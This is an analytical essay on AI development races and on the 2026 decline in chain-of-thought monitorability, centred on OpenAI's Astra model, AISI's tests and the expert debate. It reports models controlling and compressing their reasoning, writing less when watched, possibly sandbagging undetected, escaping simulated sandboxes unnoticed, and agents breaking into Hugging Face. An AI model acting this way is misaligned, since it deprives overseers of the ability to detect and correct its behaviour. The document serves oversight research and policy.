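Researchers have studied similar games, mostly to understand why developers might neglect safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another team, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

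If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, this gives 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With e at one half, it gives zero for two teams and 60% for five. A large μ means that a team gains little by cutting corners compared with its natural differences from other teams. If we treat readability as the safety measure, this corresponds to a constraint that costs little capability, and the race then does much less damage.

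The danger also rises when the teams know one another's capabilities. For two teams with μ and e at 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues model a single race in which no team can respond to what the others do, so their result conflicts less with the case for disclosure than it seems to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The most useful disclosures would show whether a developer has kept the readability constraint without revealing how close it is to the lead.

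Fudenberg and Koh find the same three outcomes as in the two-developer game when the risk of a shared disaster replaces the private benefit. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. We can reproduce this pattern by setting v to zero and varying the harm that each unreadable model does to each developer. When the harm is 2, both developers drop readability. Between 4 and 5, each does what it expects the other to do, and above 5, both keep it. Fear of a shared disaster could therefore protect readability even if readability brought no private benefit, provided developers thought unreadable models were dangerous enough.

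Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons developers race: each bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. In his main scenario, which is illustrative and not based on data from real labs, three racing labs get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, the same period takes 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in probability on average, or 44% if he assumes a less dangerous technology.

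Gan's results suggest that making developers pay for harm might not preserve readability while they still gain a lot by getting ahead. In his model, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

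In other work, a "safety tax" is the disadvantage of deploying a system that follows human values instead of an equivalent one that doesn't. The monitorability tax is closely related. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that help weaker developers catch up can backfire, because closer rivals have more reason to cut corners. Helping a developer of readable models catch up could therefore put more pressure on it to abandon readability. But all of these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed or performance, so they can be used to predict what developers would do if readability involved that trade-off, but not to test whether it does.

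### Whether developers must understand what they sell

Developers may have to understand their models to sell them. A company that can't tell why its model fails can't fix it reliably, promise a hospital that it will work as intended, or notice that training has taught it to cheat. If better understanding produces a better product, readability is part of what buyers pay for, and a developer that drops it loses business even if all its competitors drop it too. In the game, this means v is above 3. The argument is strongest when buyers suffer from the failures, can check whether a model is readable, and have to explain its decisions to someone else, as many lenders do.

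Buyers often need reliability more than understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. A developer could test an unreadable model on millions of ordinary tasks and use the results to sell it. Those tests might miss a rare failure that mainly hurts people other than the buyer, and buyers would have little reason to pay for protection against it.

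A developer can also drop the constraint and keep much of the benefit if tools for understanding unconstrained models, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, become good enough to find bugs. The value of v is then only what the developer can learn from the constraint but not from the tools. That could still be a lot, since the autoencoders' descriptions get many details wrong, but it would shrink as the tools improved.

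Market pressure may also fail to restore readability once developers have given it up. At v = 2.5, if two developers have dropped it, neither will return to it alone, because the first to do so would earn 5.5 instead of 6. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar trap in a model economy where AI agents can divert effort from useful work to passing evaluations. Under the same conditions, that economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

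The reply is weakest when a developer profits from a model before selling it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and soon afterwards that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios. A model that speeds up its developer's own research can be very valuable even if it has no customers. The developer still has reason to check such a model for cheating, but loses no sales if the model's reasoning is unreadable.

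## How readability has fared at the leading developers

Leading developers use written reasoning as their constraint, so their record depends on how readable and informative that text has stayed. It became less informative between July 2025 and December 2026, and people who know the models well disagree about why.

### From a joint request to the first warnings

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a joint paper with colleagues from universities, non-profit groups and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Korbak and colleagues described the chance to monitor chains of thought as new and fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect monitorability, measure it, and report the results. The recommendations were not binding, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the paper's authors.

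Some early measurements were reassuring. OpenAI tested controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as leaving out a particular topic. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models scored poorly. OpenAI welcomed the result because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked will probably also struggle to keep a harmful plan out of it.

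AISI doubted that such advantages would last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, non-profits and universities, and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened.

OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's follow-up tests removed about 80% of the extra concern the grading had raised about deploying those models. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress concerning thoughts, such as a wish for power. Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident.

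### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once per token. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the technique improved performance but would make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models. The problem wasn't necessarily serious in Astra itself.

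OpenAI's motive seems to have been efficiency. Hashim explains that recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, says the saving is in computing power. That would be better than public experiments have achieved, since Schwethelm and colleagues found that small looped models did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. OpenAI may have a better design, or its design may mainly save memory.

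Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", which is the danger that a false rumour creates in the two-developer game.

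A factor of two is modest for the three and a half years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Astra's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by 22% a year, which would have doubled it in that time without any loops. Astra may therefore do no more unreadable computation per token than an ordinary transformer of its generation.

But outsiders can't convert the ratio into layers or operations, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. They also can't tell from it how much the depth changed between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If both are within a factor of two of GPT-4, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, or no deeper at all. Pachocki also didn't say whether Astra's loops can use what the last run computed at earlier tokens. If they can, a count for one token would miss most of the opaque depth. When Hashim's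 publication, *Transformer*, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

The reply changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but later thought the increase in opaque depth was minor. The remaining worry was mostly about future models. Several experts told Kahn that Astra might make the technique normal, leading rivals to copy it and take it further. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thought a gradual move to many loops would be very bad.

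### What the tests found

OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. AISI had tested both models too:

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |
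| The same, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The time horizon is how long a strong student would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time without writing out its working. It rose almost ninefold, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Astra also improved greatly on both controllability tests, whose percentages aren't comparable because the tests use different instructions. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% on the company's test.

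Astra's reasoning was also harder to read than Sol's. AISI found that it was more compressed and more often contained phrases with no clear meaning, although a reader could generally still follow it. Some of the phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context.

None of these results shows that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. AISI tested abilities that could help a model evade monitoring and made no claim about whether Astra does so. OpenAI tested Astra with instructions to misbehave and avoid detection. Monitors that read only the reasoning often missed the misbehaviour. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming on a test. Even without instructions to avoid detection, Astra wrote less when it had information that a monitor would read its reasoning.

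However, when OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, a monitor always noticed that the model was working on them. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. This is reassuring about tasks whose every step would look suspicious, but less so about harmful tasks with many innocent steps, which a model could write down openly while leaving out only the purpose.

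The drop in monitorability also weakens some of the evidence that Astra is safer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors normally see actions as well, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

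### Why monitorability fell

Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 paper and later joined OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out changes in architecture and direct training on the reasoning as the main causes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki attributes the drop to several changes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary between text it trains on and text it tries to leave alone. He adds that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that better initial training lets them do more without any text.

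Some observers doubt that greater ability explains the whole change. The time horizon rose much faster than in earlier generations. OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, but Korbak reported that Astra's control increased during such training. Something about the training must have changed, and greater intelligence alone doesn't show what it was.

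Critics also noticed that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and hardly at all in some others. A general gain in ability might be expected to reduce monitorability more evenly. The comparison isn't decisive, because the tests also differ in how much reasoning they require. Another suggestion is that pretraining text now includes many discussions of how developers monitor chains of thought, from which a model could learn that its reasoning is being read.

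In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied four possible causes. They didn't measure monitorability directly. They used two stand-ins, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and the ability to control it:

| Stage or choice | Effect found |
|---|---|
| Better initial training | Improves reasoning without text |
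| Some changes in architecture | Improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the text |
| Training on data written by models | Can increase control over the text |

Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Their result also complicates the company's earlier position, since architecture can matter even if Astra's modest use of recurrence had little effect.

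The first row has the widest consequences. The researchers measured initial training by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that shows the same pattern, in which models with lower perplexity later do more without writing out their reasoning. If this relationship is causal, developers make written reasoning less necessary whenever they improve a model's ability to predict text.

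The effect of better initial training is hard to separate from the effect of architecture. Recurrent depth might itself lower perplexity by letting a model compute more per token. If so, crediting the whole improvement to initial training would understate the effect of recurrence.

### The AI Security Institute's findings

AISI published its own assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on 2 December 2026. The assessment and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), cover pre-release tests of several developers' models. The researchers found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May.

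According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. These estimates are higher than the ones in Astra's system card, but both sets imply a large jump, roughly sevenfold in December and ninefold in September.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

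In another experiment, AISI tested how well monitors work when they can't read a model's reasoning. It asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which came from a developer that AISI didn't name.

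Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the trials in which it did not refuse the task. It refused in 64% of trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

This experiment shows why readable reasoning is becoming more valuable. As models get better at making harmful actions look ordinary, a monitor that sees only actions misses more, and a model's written reasoning could supply the missing evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. The experiment can't show that Claude's reasoning has become less readable, because the monitor never saw it.

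### A trade or a by-product

The Astra case could be an early example of competition making models less readable. OpenAI adopted a technique that improves performance but adds unreadable computation, and the resulting model is harder to monitor. However, this account explains only part of what changed.

Controllability about doubled on AISI's test and nearly quadrupled on OpenAI's. Training is a likelier cause of this change than extra depth, as the November study also suggests. Extra depth could plausibly help a model solve problems without writing, but it is much less obvious why it would help a model follow an instruction to keep a topic out of its text.

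Evidence from Anthropic fits this too. Until Astra caught up, Claude models were better than OpenAI's at controlling their reasoning, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the reasoning text. Little is public about other leading developers' architectures, so we can't tell whether Anthropic or Google also uses recurrent depth.

The growth in what Astra can do without text is harder to explain. Lower perplexity, added depth and familiar test problems could all have contributed, and the published figures don't separate them. The drop in readability looks mostly like a by-product of more capable models and the way OpenAI trains them, though a deliberate choice of architecture may also have contributed by an unknown amount.

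OpenAI also made choices that suggest it values readability. Its researchers said they had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. The company also monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which it says takes significant compute. Still, OpenAI knew about the drop in monitorability when it released the model, so it accepted the drop even if it hadn't intended it.

Written reasoning constrains a model only on tasks too hard to do without it, so the constraint can weaken considerably as models improve, even if no developer drops it. Without writing out its working, Sol could not solve a problem that takes a student 20 minutes, but Astra can. OpenAI never removed the rule that longer reasoning goes through text, but if Astra solves such a problem without writing anything, a monitor may have nothing to read.

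This makes coordination harder than the two-developer game suggests. Agreeing to avoid loops would mean giving up one technique, but agreeing to avoid lower perplexity would mean giving up much of the developers' progress. For some sensitive work, they could still accept the monitorability tax and use smaller models that reason for longer.

### Whether to rely on written reasoning

Greenblatt and Nanda think developers should fight to keep reasoning readable. Greenblatt helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and would have learned far less if the agents had reasoned in hidden states. He accepts that written reasoning has limits, but values it because models still need it and it is mostly in ordinary language.

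Nanda calls reading a model's reasoning the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and rejects the idea that other interpretability methods make it unnecessary. His view carries some weight because he works on those methods. Greenblatt doesn't expect the other methods to work well enough within a year. If they do overtake monitors that read reasoning, he thinks it may be because the reasoning has lost nearly all its value.

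Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues, by contrast, that written reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy requiring it to stay legible will eventually fail. He considers the work to protect its legibility worthwhile, but he doesn't want that legibility to become a principle everyone coordinates around. He thinks efforts to understand models should go far beyond written reasoning.

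Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. He also cited research on measuring when written reasoning can be trusted. Achiam answered that the whole approach is unsound as a basis for safety, so the problem isn't only timing.

Nanda mainly defends the value of legible reasoning today, while Achiam mainly warns against depending on it later, so both could support preserving it while developing alternatives. They disagree more about whether developers should require legible reasoning even when it reduces capability. Achiam's case against such a requirement would be stronger if a replacement existed. Natural language autoencoders currently get many details wrong, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many newer monitoring techniques work.

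His warning does apply to a developer that already depends on monitoring chains of thought. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", yet it remains central to how the company looks for misalignment. OpenAI is investigating alternatives that read activations. Until one works, any drop in monitorability also weakens the evidence that its models behave well.

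### Remedies and who could check them

Developers could make public commitments. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. It doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model crosses it. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding reasoning in hidden states. As an example of restraint, the Frontier Model Forum says a developer could pass up a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Here too, the Forum allows other considerations to override its advice.

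Customers couldn't verify most such promises. OpenAI doesn't offer Astra with reasoning switched off, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the test of how it performs without written reasoning. Users may also see only summaries of its reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

A second option is to publish opaque serial depth. Pachocki's statement is close to what Sheffield and colleagues recommend, since it compares one model's depth with another's. To make the comparison checkable, OpenAI would have to use a model whose design is public and state how it counted depth. An auditor with access to the architecture could then recalculate the figure, and anyone can do so for open-weight models.

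Depth reports would show a move towards many loops. They would not show a drop in monitorability caused by better prediction or by training, which OpenAI mostly blames for the drop in Astra. Nor would they show direct pressure on the reasoning text. The developers of at least one open-weight model trained its reasoning heavily against a reward model, which does not change depth.

draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would help to reveal whether a model exceeds the level that its perplexity predicts. An institute such as AISI could measure the second quantity itself, but it would need access to the base model, before later training, to check the first. Perplexities are also comparable only if developers use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide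 it into tokens.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the reports that the 2025 paper requested go to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The AI Office could compare filings from one model to the next and ask why monitorability had changed. Outsiders would benefit less because the filings aren't public. The filings also depend on the developer's own measurements unless officials or independent experts test the model too.

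Outside auditors could check the most if they had enough access and time. With limited access to Astra, AISI measured several relevant abilities before release, but testing time was short and it couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, the setting where monitoring matters most. In Redwood's review of the accidental grading, the reviewer could judge whether OpenAI's experiments supported its conclusions, but the evidence came from OpenAI's own investigation.

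People across much of the dispute support audits. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compared the argument about Astra to judging a public company's finances from social media posts instead of audited accounts. He wants legislation to establish independent technical assessments. Pachocki wants governments to require safety standards, enforced by auditors, public agencies or international bodies. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds that greater capability must not reduce scrutiny, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

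Auditors could also check whether developers use methods that repair monitorability. The training method from Anwar and colleagues, which partly restored the reasoning of a model trained to be brief, also improved monitorability in two other models. One had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor, and the other's reasoning had degraded after training on artificial documents. The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Auditors would have to test a model trained this way with monitors and tasks that the developer hadn't used in training, because OpenAI found that Astra could make itself look less monitorable when told to.
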